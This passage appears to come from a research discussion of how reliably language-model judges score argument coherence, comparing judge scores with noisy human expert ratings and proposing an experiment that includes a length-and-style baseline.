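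Direct ratings of argument quality show how noisy human judgements are, which limits how closely coherence scores can be expected to correlate with them. A judge asked about quality can consider whether the premises are true, which a coherence prompt often rules out. A judge that fails even then, as Claude Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia, is unlikely to do better with a narrower question.

The inference is weaker for flow and completeness in mathematics or planning. It is much easier to judge whether version B shows where the 42 came from than whether an objection to utilitarianism succeeds, and people agree more readily about the former. So a judge that does badly on philosophy may still be adequate for arithmetic.

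To connect the two kinds of evidence, a researcher could have a judge score the critiques in LMCA for flow, contradiction and completeness alone, then compare those scores with the experts' overall ratings among critiques of the same position. The comparison would need a baseline that uses only length and writing style, since both help to identify strong critiques in this collection. If the mapping above is right, flow scores should correlate more closely with the experts' clarity ratings than with their strength ratings, and none of the three scores should reliably identify critiques that are clear and consistent but wrong.
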